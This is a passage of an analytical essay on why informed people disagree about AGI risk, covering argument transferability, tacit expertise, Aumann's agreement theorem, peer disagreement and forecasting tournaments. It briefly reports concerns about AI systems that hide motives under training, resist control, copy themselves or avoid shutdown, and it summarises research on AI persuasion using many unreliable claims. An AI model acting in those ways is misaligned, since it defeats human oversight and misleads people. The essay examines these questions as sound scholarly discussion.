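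Goertzel sees language models as evidence against the orthogonality thesis because developers can influence the models' values through training. But this seems to support the thesis, since if training can give a capable model better values, it can presumably also give it worse ones, as appears to have happened with Grok.

The two sides also disagree about whether lessons from today's models will carry over to much stronger ones. Barnett and colleagues expect a long middle period in which AI can resist control in some circumstances but cannot take over the world, much as Microsoft is hard to shut down but cannot defeat humanity. In their view, developers could use that period to find and correct problems, as they did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. MIRI replies that many problems do not appear until a system is dangerous, and that training against visible symptoms may only hide the motives behind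 them. Developers could test part of this disagreement by checking whether corrections that worked on one generation of models still work on the next. Repeated failures would support MIRI and repeated successes would support Barnett and colleagues, although MIRI could still doubt that the corrections would work on a system that no longer needed to cooperate.

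## Whether a heuristic argument can be passed on

The Singularity Institute's members had referred Goertzel to Yudkowsky's many posts for their reasons, and Goertzel referred people who doubted his AGI designs to his own publications. Both were confident for reasons that a reader could not get from a short text. How much weight to give such confidence depends on why the reasons are missing.

### A test that readers must take on trust

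Mathematicians have a strict standard for what a written proof must contain, which Easwaran (2009), in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*, called transferability. A proof is transferable if an expert can become convinced of its conclusion just by considering the steps on the page, without having to trust the author or know how the author found the steps. More generally, an argument is transferable if any competent reader can get its full force from the text alone.

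Easwaran was answering the philosopher Don Fallis, who had argued in *What Do Mathematicians Want?* (2002) and elsewhere that mathematicians have no good reason to reject probabilistic proofs. These proofs rely on random trials, and running more trials can make the chance of error as small as anyone likes. Mathematicians do accept some very long proofs that probably contain mistakes. The proof of one classification theorem in algebra takes up around 10,000 pages, and nobody has been able to follow all of it.

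The main example is the Miller-Rabin test, which checks whether a large number n is prime. A computer picks a smaller number at random and does a quick calculation with it. If n is prime, the calculation never shows otherwise. If n is not prime, at least three quarters of the smaller numbers expose it. A number that is not prime therefore survives k rounds with probability at most

(1/4)ᵏ

A composite number has less than a one in a billion chance of passing 15 rounds of the Miller–Rabin primality test. About one number in 230 near 10¹⁰⁰ is prime, so if a number picked at random from that range passes all 15 rounds, the odds that it is prime are more than four million to one.

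Someone who runs such a test cannot pass this confidence on by publishing the numbers that the computer picked. For example, testing with 72 of the 90 smaller numbers shows that 91 = 7 × 13 is not prime, but testing with the other 18 does not. Someone who runs four rounds with random numbers has a 1 in 625 chance of missing all 72. But someone who wants 91 to look prime can search for four of the other 18, such as 9, 10, 12 and 16, and publish those. Readers who repeat the calculations will find no mistake in them. The calculations support the conclusion only if nobody chose the numbers to fit it, and readers have to take the tester's word for that.

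A standard list of numbers, perhaps from the digits of π, would not fully solve this, because an author who needs only one prime from a large set could search the set for a number that happens to pass the test with every number on the list.

Jackson (2009), in *Randomized Arguments are Transferable*, objected that readers can rerun the test with their own random numbers. Easwaran had already answered that such readers acquire new evidence rather than the author's argument. Jackson pointed out that readers of ordinary proofs also do some of the work in their own way. One reader may check that 3/10 is less than 4/13 by cross-multiplying and another by comparing decimals, but the proof still counts as transferable.

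D'Alessandro argues in *Transferable and Fixable Proofs* that the proofs mathematicians accept are not always transferable. Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture, for example, had gaps and some incorrect statements, which other experts repaired using his methods.

Jackson seems right that readers don't need the author's random numbers if they can generate their own in seconds. But readers of an argument about AI often can't redo what the text leaves out, because it is somebody's twenty years of experience.

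### What reaches the reader

Part of any heuristic argument can be passed on. Colleagues can check the figures in the engineer's argument about the message program, but they do not have the engineer's experience of how often senders act independently. They also cannot tell from the text whether the engineer thought of power cuts and decided not to mention them. So they can see which conclusion the argument supports, but they may have much less reason than the engineer to believe it.

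Intuitions can also be passed on, if readers share them. Easwaran's example is a 1963 paper by the philosopher Edmund Gettier, which describes people whose beliefs are true and justified but do not seem to amount to knowledge. Readers who agree about these cases can reason from them to his conclusion without trusting him. If Gettier had asked readers to accept the conclusion because he had a strong intuition about it, they would have needed to know how reliable his intuitions were.

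### Missing background

In *Expecting Short Inferential Distances* (2007), Yudkowsky discussed arguments that fail because the audience is too many steps away from the conclusion. If a biologist says that evolution is the simplest explanation, a physicist will find this a powerful argument, knowing how often simple theories have succeeded. Someone without that background may find it mildly interesting and wonder why the biologist is so sure. Yudkowsky thought people expect these distances to be short because humans evolved in small bands whose members shared nearly all their knowledge. That explanation is speculative, but it isn't needed to support his advice that a speaker should start from what the audience already accepts, which is often several steps further back than the speaker assumes.

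Goertzel complained of the same difficulty in *Parable of the Researcher and the Tribesman* (2008). Someone on his mailing list had repeatedly claimed that he had given no argument for his AGI designs, and wanted one in a few nontechnical paragraphs. Goertzel replied with a story he called "somewhat condescending and silly". A medical researcher tells a tribesman that he can probably cure the man's son within a decade. He has a compound that blocks the protein responsible for the disease, though it makes rats sick, and he knows that chemists have removed such side effects from similar compounds. The tribesman asks whether the drug has cured anyone. It has not, and the tribesman points out that the people who sold him useless diet pills also wore white coats.

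Goertzel argued that a theory can give someone good reasons for confidence in a drug or a program before anybody has finished it. This is true, but the tribesman is also reasoning well. An honest researcher and a quack would both tell him to read the papers, so that answer doesn't help him tell them apart. The researcher also has evidence that Goertzel lacked, since chemists had fixed similar compounds before, whereas nobody had turned a design like CogPrime into an AGI.

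Teaching can supply the missing background, but it can take a lot of explanation. Goertzel estimated that the first three quarters of a popular account of his work would have to explain general background, and said this was partly why he had not written one. Readers without time to learn the background can ask someone who has it and has no stake in the answer. But shared background is not always enough for people to agree on how strong an argument is. Richard Loosemore and Pei Wang, both AGI researchers, could follow Goertzel's work and still disagreed with important parts of it.

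### Tacit skill

Sometimes experts cannot state their reasons even to each other. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this kind of knowledge tacit. Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could tell that an infant had a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive. When researchers asked how they knew, the nurses at first could not say.

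The researchers then asked about particular infants, one incident at a time, and identified signs the nurses had been using. Some were not yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at another hospital confirmed the findings, which the researchers turned into a training programme. Careful interviewing can therefore make part of a tacit skill explicit, so that others can learn and test it.

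In other cases nobody needs to make the skill explicit, because people can check its results. Weaker players may never have found a chess grandmaster's move themselves, but they can recognise that it is good once somebody explains it. Similarly, if a designer's hunches led to a working AGI, it would hardly matter where the hunches came from. But someone who has to decide today whether to fund the design doesn't yet have a result to check.

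Interviewers could try the nurses' method on AI designers by asking what made a particular search look likely to get stuck, then checking those signs against new searches. They could not do this for the judgement that a whole design will become generally intelligent, because there are no past successes to ask about and no test results to compare with the answers.

### Selected considerations

Authors also choose which considerations to present, which puts their readers in the same position as readers of the primality test. Suppose that 20 considerations bear on a claim, and that 12 of them favour it if it is true and 8 if it is false. In either case, an author can show readers 8 considerations that all favour the claim.

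The eight considerations are very strong evidence if somebody drew them at random. There are 495 ways to choose eight considerations from twelve and only one way to choose eight from eight, so the likelihood ratio is 495. If an advocate picked them, the text is identical but the ratio is 1, because the advocate could have found eight whether or not the claim was true.

An honest advocate can still give a one-sided argument. Someone who has spent ten years on a design has probably thought much more about how to make it work than about why it might fail. A longer explanation does not help if it only adds considerations from the same side.

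When an author selects which considerations to present, an equally knowledgeable opponent can supply many of those left out. If each side lists everything it can find, the reader might see twelve considerations against eight and can tell which side they favor overall. Readers can also search for considerations themselves, much as Jackson's readers choose their own random numbers. Before the evidence exists, authors can state which results they will report and what would count against their argument.

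### When intuitions are stronger than arguments

Muehlhauser and Goertzel largely failed to convince each other in their 2012 dialogue, and at the end Goertzel suggested why. He had a strong intuition that people could develop OpenCog into a human-level intelligence, and that it would turn out benevolent if they raised it properly. But he could fully justify by argument only that this seemed plausible. He thought the institute's members were in the same position, believing strongly in the Scary Idea but able to argue only that a superhuman AGI might plausibly kill everyone.

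Goertzel also hoped to pass his intuition on by interesting people enough in OpenCog that they would help build it and develop intuitions of their own. Apprentices learn tacit skills this way. But people who come to doubt a project are likely to leave it, so the intuitions of those who remain are weaker evidence than their number suggests.

Wei Dai, a contributor to the forum Less Wrong, responded in *Strong intutions. Weak arguments. What to do?* (2012) by proposing that bystanders estimate how reliable each side's intuitions are and form a weighted mixture of the two positions. To choose the weights, they could consider what kind of thinking probably produced the intuitions, how many people hold them, and how accurate those people's past intuitions were. Dai also proposed that the participants volunteer this information, and that they weigh their own intuitions as a bystander would when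 making an important decision.

The proposal treats the fact that somebody has an intuition as evidence, which is legitimate but requires trust. The result also depends heavily on how much weight each side gets. Suppose one side puts the chance of disaster at 90% and the other at 5%. A bystander who trusts them equally arrives at 47.5%, while one who gives the second side nine times as much weight arrives at 13.5%.

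Some commenters disagreed that intuition was the problem. One thought that Goertzel and Muehlhauser had communicated badly and should have slowed down to make sure they were discussing the same thing. Another thought a go-between could have made some of Goertzel's intuitions clearer, and noted that readers had wrongly taken him to believe that any AGI would be friendly. Communication did fail, but explaining the intuitions better would not have supplied evidence that neither side had.

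Others doubted that bystanders should give intuitions any weight. One suggested that people should ignore a strong intuition if they cannot turn it into a proof. That would have been bad advice for the nurses. Another said that people who have made up their minds need a proof or an experiment, such as a program that improves itself even in some narrow way. This is sensible when somebody can run the experiment, but Wei Dai was asking what to believe until then.

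A more useful suggestion was to look at what caused an intuition. The cause should count in the intuition's favour if it would be evidence when stated properly, and against it otherwise. Someone still has to identify the cause, which may be hard when the person who has the intuition cannot.

The commenters had little evidence for judging reliability. One recalled that Goertzel ran an AGI company with more than 100 employees during the dot-com boom and thought it was close to success when the bubble burst. That counts against his intuitions about how near AGI is. Another replied that Goertzel's intuitions at least came from building systems, whereas the institute's came from idealised models, and dismissed its staff as incompetent. By this point the commenters were judging each side's reliability largely by whether they agreed with it, so the weight they gave each side's intuitions could not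 settle the original dispute.

The number of people who share an intuition can also mislead if they did not reach it independently. One participant thought that most people who stayed on Less Wrong developed these intuitions by learning to think more like Yudkowsky.

The difficulty remained when people later tried to assess a single forecaster. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* made an overall claim about how far people should defer to Yudkowsky. After a long discussion, its author wrote that a second version would either drop that claim or defend it more explicitly.

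### Where expert intuition deserves trust

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein studied which professionals have reliable intuitions. Klein had spent much of his career on the successes of experts such as fire commanders, and Kahneman had spent much of his on errors of judgement. They expected to disagree, but they settled on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to contain reliable cues, and the person must have had a chance to learn them through long practice with prompt and clear feedback. Nurses and fire commanders meet both conditions, but people who pick individual stocks do not, because the price already reflects any useful public information.

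An expert's confidence is a poor substitute for these conditions. Kahneman and Klein found that confidence often depends on how consistent the available information is rather than how good it is, so people can become very sure of a judgment based on weak, redundant evidence.

Applied to AI, the conditions give different answers for different judgements, even when the same person makes them.

| Judgement | Regular cues? | Prompt, clear feedback? |
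|---|---|---|
| Whether a search method will get stuck on a familiar kind of problem | Often | Yes, when the program runs |
| Whether a small change will help a neural network to predict text | Often, across many similar experiments | Yes, after a test run |
| Whether a complete design will become an AGI | Unknown, since nobody has a set of past successes | Only after years, if at all |
| Whether AGI will end the human race | Unknown, since it has no precedent | No, or only when it is too late |

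Kahneman and Klein think experts are normally skilled at some judgments in their field but not others, which they call fractionated expertise. A financial analyst may be good at judging whether a company will sell its products but bad at judging whether its shares are underpriced, yet feel equally sure of both judgments. Goertzel had years of feedback on whether particular programs worked. This is a reason to take his view of a component such as MOSES seriously, but a much weaker reason to accept his view of what all the components would do together.

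Feedback can also reinforce a bad intuition. Kahneman and Klein cite an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, did not wash his hands, and so infected the patients himself.

People who forecast catastrophe face a milder version of this problem. Yudkowsky and Soares's years of failing to find a way to make AI safe would be good feedback if independent evidence showed that each idea they considered had failed. To the extent that they reject ideas because of the same intuitions that led to their forecast, the rejections add little support for it. Experiments on existing models can check ideas more independently, but only the ideas that people can try on those models.

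Either side's intuitions could still be right, but Kahneman and Klein say that intuitions without a basis in specific experience are less trustworthy. For claims like those in the last two rows of the table, a bystander should therefore rely mainly on the stated arguments and give only a little weight to any confidence on either side that goes beyond what those arguments support.

### Being persuaded and having good reasons

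An argument can also persuade readers more than it should. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013), the psychiatrist Scott Alexander recalled a friend's complaint that too few people had the basic skill of accepting a conclusion when given a valid argument for it. Alexander agreed at first, then decided that it would be terrible if people did this. He could out-argue most people with little education whether or not he was right, so if they believed every argument they could not answer, they would believe whatever a clever speaker wanted. He had been in their position when reading fringe works of ancient history. They convinced him until he read the rebuttals, and then the replies to the rebuttals convinced him too.

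His case is strong where readers cannot tell good arguments from bad ones. Suppose a skilled speaker can produce an argument that a certain listener cannot rebut for 90% of true claims and 85% of false ones. The listener's failure to rebut an argument then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.06, so it should barely change their belief. If an expert could rebut the arguments for all but 15% of the false claims, the expert's ratio would be 6. It is therefore reasonable to distrust arguments in subjects one does not know, but an expert who also distrusted them in their own field would discard good evidence. Even a novice does not have to reject the conclusion, and can keep the probability they started with.

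AI has made skilled persuasion much easier to obtain. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the experiments on political attitudes, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging messages with an AI or a human who argued for it. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had helped to choose the proposals and spent about eight paid hours researching them. The debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with a neutral conversation, and AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

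The AI's advantage seems to have come from quantity. AI replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited an AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI. The unrestricted AI systems made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. Across the groups, the number of claims strongly predicted how far participants were persuaded, although the experiments did not show why.

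Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. The share of a persuader's claims that were false also had almost no relation to whether participants thought the persuader had lied or made things up. So a change of mind after such a conversation is weak evidence that the conclusion is well supported. The participants were paid volunteers discussing policy with strangers. Experts reading about their own subject might do better, but most people who read about AGI are not experts.

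When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the effect of the AI conversations had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect of the human conversations. Waiting before acting on an argument may therefore remove much of its persuasive effect, though perhaps just as much for good arguments as for bad ones.

The same systems could help readers who lack the background, because they can explain as many steps as each reader needs. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that persuasive AI might leave people better informed if its claims are accurate, but accuracy varied widely between the models they tested.

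Readers can judge an AI's accuracy by checking only some of its claims, provided that they choose which ones. If 12 of an AI's 37 claims are false, five picked at random have only about a 12% chance of all being true. The AI cannot have prepared those five specially, so this check avoids the weakness of the published primality test. The check does not reveal what the AI left out, but a reader can look for omissions by asking another system, or a person who disagrees, to make the best case for the other side. If that case seems just as hard to answer, the reader has little reason to move towards either conclusion.

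## Why informed and rational people can disagree

Suppose two people share the same background, have heard the best case for each side, and trust each other to be honest. One still thinks AGI will probably end the human race, and the other thinks this very unlikely. According to a well-known theorem, they cannot both be perfectly rational if they started from the same prior.

### Aumann's theorem

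In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) proved that two people with the same prior must give a claim the same probability if their probabilities are common knowledge, meaning that both know them, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end. This holds even if the two have seen different evidence and neither knows what the other saw.

In an example adapted from Aumann, somebody draws one of four cards, numbered 1 to 4, and Alice and Bob each estimate the probability that it is 1 or 4. Alice learns only whether the card is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4), and Bob learns only whether it is the 4. Both know this arrangement. The card is the 1, so Alice learns that it is low and says 1/2, while Bob learns that it is not the 4 and says 1/3.

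Before they speak, Alice and Bob can each work out the other's figure. Alice knows that the card is not the 4, so Bob must be at 1/3, and Bob knows that Alice would be at 1/2 either way. They can still disagree because the figures are not yet common knowledge. As far as Bob can tell, the card might be the 3, in which case Alice would not know whether he was at 1/3 or at 1. Once Bob announces 1/3, Alice would drop to 0 if the card were high, because it could only be the 3. She repeats 1/2 instead, so Bob learns that the card is low and moves to 1/2.

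The general proof starts with the set of possibilities that their common knowledge leaves open, which is 1 and 2 by the end of the card example. Alice's private information divides this set into pieces. If it is common knowledge that her probability for the claim is q, it must be q in every piece, since otherwise there would still be some doubt. The probability of the claim over the whole set is an average over the pieces, so it is also q. Bob's information divides the same set differently, but the same reasoning shows that the probability over the whole set equals his probability, r. With a shared prior, the claim has only one probability over that set, so q = r.

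People might still fail to agree because the conversation would take too long. Scott Aaronson expected to find this, but Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement*, showed in 2005 that it is not a major obstacle. For two people with the same prior to come within ε of each other with high probability, it is enough to exchange a number of bits on the order of

1/ε²

This number roughly quadruples if they halve the gap they will tolerate, but it does not depend on how much either of them knows. The calculations would still take real people far too long.

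Aaronson also showed how much such an exchange would differ from ordinary conversation. Suppose Bob puts the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5%, and Alice replies that she puts it at 90%. If both are ideal reasoners with the same prior, Alice should expect Bob's new estimate to be 90% on average, whereas in real life she might hope to move him to 10% or 15%. She should expect this because her 90% is already her best guess at what a better-informed estimate would be, and Bob's new estimate will use both his own evidence and what he learns from hers.

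People can agree on an estimate that is much less accurate than the one they would reach by pooling what they know. Suppose Alice and Bob each toss a coin in private and want the probability that the coins match. Both say 50%, so they agree at once and learn nothing from each other, although they would be certain if they shared their results. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* proves that people who agree are also close to their pooled estimate if, roughly, a new piece of information helps someone less the more they already know. The coin example doesn't meet this condition, because one result helps only someone who knows the other.

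### Which premises fail in real disputes

If two people exchange probabilities, talk for a long time and still disagree, at least one of the theorem's premises must not hold for them. Aumann noticed that people who respect each other's opinions often "disagree heartily". He thought this might be evidence against common priors, but not conclusive, because people can respect each other's ability and still suspect each other of systematic bias. If Goertzel believed the Singularity Institute's members had reached their estimates through fear, hearing those estimates would give him little reason to change his own.

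How much to trust another person's estimate is also hard to quantify. In another of Aumann's examples, two people toss the same coin, which may be biased, and neither knows how many tosses the other made. One gets three heads in four tosses and the other gets one head in four, so their probabilities for heads on the next toss are 2/3 and 1/3. But someone who tossed once and got heads would also say 2/3. The theorem implies that the two will agree if they keep exchanging estimates, because they share a prior about how many tosses each was likely to make. People who argue about AGI have no shared prior about how much good thinking went into another person's estimate of 90%.

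The theorem also assumes that both people apply Bayes's rule perfectly and that this is common knowledge. Real people overlook some of what follows from their evidence, so two people who have thought of different considerations can disagree without contradicting the theorem.

Most criticism has been about the assumption of a common prior. The economist John Harsanyi argued that people who had always received exactly the same information would have no rational basis for different probabilities. Aaronson supports this by asking where different priors come from. If two people's priors differ because they had different teachers or friends, then they had the same prior before those influences and now differ only in their experience. If the difference comes from their genes, they can ask why a prior from one set of genes deserves more trust than a prior from another.

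This is a good reason for people to be less attached to their priors. It does not establish which prior they should adopt instead, so two people who both accept it might still disagree.

### Accepting an argument and still disagreeing

People with different priors can remain far apart in their beliefs even when they agree completely about an argument. Suppose two people both give an argument for some claim a likelihood ratio of 5. One started at 1%, or odds of 1:99, and moves to 5:99, which is about 5%. The other started at 30%, or 3:7, and moves to 15:7, which is about 68%. The gap between them has grown from 29 percentage points to 63, although both applied Bayes's rule correctly.

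| Independent arguments, each with a ratio of 5 | Person who started at 1% | Person who started at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 68% |
| 2 | 20% | 91% |
| 3 | 56% | 98% |
| 5 | 97% | 99.9% |

People who start with different priors end up close together once they have enough independent evidence, which is why they can agree about a medicine after several large trials. There are few independent arguments for or against claims about AGI, so people are likely to keep disagreeing about them.

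People's priors often depend on their reference class, the set of past cases they compare with the present one. In 2012, an investor who compared CogPrime with other projects that had promised human-level AI would have found no successes, while one who compared it with software projects run by experienced teams would have found many. CogPrime belongs to both classes, and the record does not show which is the better guide.

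People can also disagree about the ratio. Suppose two people give a claim a 30% chance of being true before they see an argument for it. They agree that somebody would have found an argument this good 50% of the time if the claim were true, but one thinks it would have happened 10% of the time if the claim were false, and the other thinks 33%. Their ratios are 5 and about 1.5, so they end at 68% and 39%. For most heuristic arguments, nobody has counted how often equally good ones turn out to support false claims.

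Finally, informed people may disagree about whether a second argument is independent of the first or only restates it. Arguments that AGI is dangerous often come from the same small group of writers, so readers who agree about each argument may still disagree about how many of them are independent.

### Can both sides be reasonable?

One of the two people may still be irrational, because they may have started from an unreasonable prior. Philosophers also disagree about whether the same body of evidence can make more than one degree of belief in a claim rational. Permissivists hold that it can, while defenders of the uniqueness thesis hold that it makes at most one rational.

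Roger White defended uniqueness in *Epistemic Permissiveness* (2005). Suppose a juror thinks the evidence in a trial makes it rational either to believe the defendant guilty or to believe him innocent. White asked why this juror should weigh the evidence instead of taking a pill that produces one of the two beliefs at random. The resulting belief would be just as rational and, it seems, just as likely to be true. If relying on the pill would be absurd, the juror must think the evidence favours one answer.

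Thomas Kelly replied in *Evidence Can Be Permissive* (2013) that uniqueness is an extremely strong claim. If two people with the same information give a candidate a 70% and a 71% chance of winning an election, uniqueness implies that at least one of them is being unreasonable. Kelly also drew on William James's observation that people want both to believe truths and to avoid errors. Somebody who cares more about avoiding errors may reasonably wait for more evidence before believing something. This explains differences in what people accept better than differences in the probabilities they assign, since a person can be cautious about accepting a claim and still give it a 70% probability.

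Miriam Schoenfield answered the pill argument more directly in *Permission to Believe* (2014). She held that people reason by different epistemic standards, which are their ways of getting from evidence to degrees of belief. People think their own standards tend to lead to the truth, so they would consider a random pill a worse method. This explains how someone can think an opponent rational and still prefer their own view. But it doesn't help a bystander who has to choose between the two sets of standards.

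White's argument is strongest against wide permissivism, the view that the same evidence could justify both near-certainty and near-disbelief. Kelly's election example makes permissivism plausible only over a narrow range of probabilities. Someone could consistently think that informed people with the same evidence may reasonably put the risk from AGI at either 5% or 10%, but that 0.1% and 90% cannot both be reasonable.

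Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, gave a reason to expect a fairly wide range of reasonable views before a scientific question is settled. In *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* (1977), he listed five criteria that scientists share: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. But each is imprecise, and they can conflict. Copernicus's system was no more accurate than Ptolemy's until Kepler revised it decades later, and it was inconsistent with the physics of the time. It was simpler in one sense, because it needed fewer circles to explain roughly how the planets move, but it didn't make their positions any simpler to calculate. Astronomers who shared all five criteria could therefore disagree about which system to choose.

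AGI designs in 2012 also had different strengths. CogPrime had the broader scope, because it included an explicit account of memory, reasoning and goals, while neural networks had better results on the few tasks where anyone could measure accuracy. Kuhn thought disagreement over such choices was useful, because scientists who all followed the same rule would all abandon a young theory at the same moment. Disagreement spreads the risk of choosing wrongly. That is a good reason to fund several designs, but a weaker reason to tolerate different views of a danger to everyone, since one group's mistake could then harm the others too.

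### Why proof leaves less room

A proof can lead people to agree even when their priors differ. Suppose a carefully checked proof is a million times more likely to exist if a statement is true than if it is false. After seeing such a proof, someone who started at 1% and someone who started at 30% would both end above 99.9%. Before November 2026, Odlyzko was agnostic about the Riemann hypothesis, while most mathematicians thought it was probably true. The proof made that difference unimportant without anyone having to decide whose prior was better.

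Anyone who rejects a proof's conclusion must reject an assumption or find a faulty step, so people who disagree know where to look. Two people can agree about every sentence of a heuristic argument and still disagree about how much it supports the conclusion. When a proof is about a real machine, people can still disagree about the proof's assumptions and specification.

### Disagreement between equals

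People who cannot settle a dispute by proof have to decide how the disagreement itself should affect their confidence. In a simple case that David Christensen considered in 2007, two friends who are equally good at arithmetic work out in their heads what each diner owes in a restaurant. One gets $43 and the other $45. It seems clear that both should become much less confident in their answers, and that neither may assume the other made the mistake.

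The conciliatory view holds that when equals disagree, they should move towards each other's opinions. Kelly's objection, which is the main one, is that this neglects the original evidence. If one person reasoned well from the evidence and the other badly, it seems wrong for both to move equally far. The view also seems to undermine itself, because equally able philosophers reject it, so supporters who apply it consistently should doubt it.

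On the steadfast view, someone who reasoned correctly may keep their original opinion. The main objection is that someone who reasoned badly also feels sure they reasoned correctly. Adam Elga pointed out that the view also has an absurd consequence. If two friends who split restaurant bills always kept their own answers, each could count every disagreement as another mistake by the other, and become convinced of being the better calculator without ever checking a bill.

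The conciliatory view seems right about the restaurant case because the friends have a record of equal accuracy that does not depend on the bill they disagree about. Such a record is much harder to find in disputes about AGI. Elga noted that people in complicated moral and political disputes also disagree about many related questions, so they may not regard each other as equals. Somebody who thinks the Singularity Institute was wrong about AI, the mind and how technology develops has little reason to treat its members as equals on whether AGI is dangerous, and the members could say the same of their critics.

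### Two attempts to make people agree

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether people could persuade one another about such risks. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts over periods of up to about two years. They discussed 172 questions in teams from June to October. The institute could not reward them for being right about the year 2100, so it offered bonuses for writing persuasive explanations and for predicting other participants' forecasts.

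The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of discussion, neither side had materially changed the other's views.

The tournament was an imperfect test of what good discussion can achieve. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, participants described hastily written notes, replies that took more than a week, and teammates they knew only as anonymous usernames. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts were also not a random sample. About 42% had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

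In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with 22 people, and Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). Eleven participants were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven were concerned about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, had recommended most of the concerned group. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other side, and they began by summarising each other's views.

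| Chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

An existential catastrophe here meant extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said they did so because of government and public reactions to AI, not because of anything the sceptics had said. The two groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not seem to explain much of their disagreement.

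It is not even clear where the middle between the two sides is. The average of 0.12% and 20% is about 10%, but if each side changed its odds by the same factor, they would meet at 1.7%.

### What the groups disagreed about

The participants looked for cruxes, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates. One of the best was whether METR, which evaluates AI models, or a similar group would find that models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median sceptic gave such a finding a 1% chance and the median concerned participant 25%. Yet for a typical pair, learning the answer would on average narrow the 22.7-percentage-point gap between their estimates by only about 1.2 points.

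The two sides also disagreed about what would count as evidence. The median forecast on each side was a 5% chance that by 2030 most people who had thought carefully about alignment would agree on a solution that should work in principle. If that happened, the median concerned participant would lower their estimate of the risk from AI from 25% to 2%, a likelihood ratio of about 1/16, while the median sceptic would not change theirs. Ten participants thought the risk would be higher if the world economy grew by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, eight thought it would be lower and four saw no effect.

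The most informative question for the sceptics was whether superforecasters would change their estimates, and for the concerned group it was whether AI safety researchers would. Rosenberg and colleagues found that both groups trusted authorities similar to themselves much more than those on the other side. Elga expected people to do this in complicated disputes, and it prevents the exchange of estimates that Aumann's theorem relies on.

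These differences reflected different reference classes. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that the sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of others, as happened to large mammals on most continents when humans arrived. The concerned group was also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics wanted demonstrations. The sceptics' caution is partly justified because small errors multiply in long arguments, but it would also have led them to ignore a correct argument about something that nobody could yet demonstrate.

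The sceptics and the concerned group agreed about more than their headline estimates suggest. The median forecast in both groups was about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant areas. The sceptics saw a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that AI would lead to a very bad outcome within the next thousand years, such as extinction, the loss of half the population or a severe drop in well-being. Much of their disagreement was about timing. The sceptics expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in about 2450, and the concerned group expected this in 2045.

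### Who forecast AI progress better

By the time of the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the tournament's questions had resolved. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so than the experts. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by that year, and the experts 8.6%. Across this and three other AI benchmarks, the superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%.

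A single fact, that language models improved faster than expected, probably accounts for all four results. If so, together they favour the experts by a factor of perhaps 2 to 4, about as much as the result of one good question would. If the four results were independent, the factor would be about 65.

The experts and the superforecasters were nearly equally accurate across all subjects, and simple methods such as extending the current trend did at least as well as the typical participant. Both groups underestimated the cost of green hydrogen in 2024, which was $7.50 per kilogram. The experts had expected $3.50 and the superforecasters $4.50. The institute also found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on short-run questions and their estimates of long-run risks, so accuracy over three years gave little help in deciding whose estimates for 2100 to believe.

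The two groups' forecasts are closer in later surveys. The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys superforecasters and a broader set of experts, including economists and people in industry. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the experts gave AI a 10% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2027, and the superforecasters gave similar figures. The Riemann hypothesis is one of these problems, so both groups were again surprised.

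*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that by the spring of 2026 the superforecasters had raised their expectations of AI's impact about twice as much as the experts had. The median forecast in both groups was an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happened, the superforecasters expected it in 2047 and the experts in 2050. Four months of argument in 2022 had changed hardly anyone's forecast, so AI's visible progress probably did more to bring the two groups together. However, these questions are about what AI will be able to do, and in 2023 the two sides had largely agreed about that while disagreeing about the risk of extinction.

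### How much bias explains

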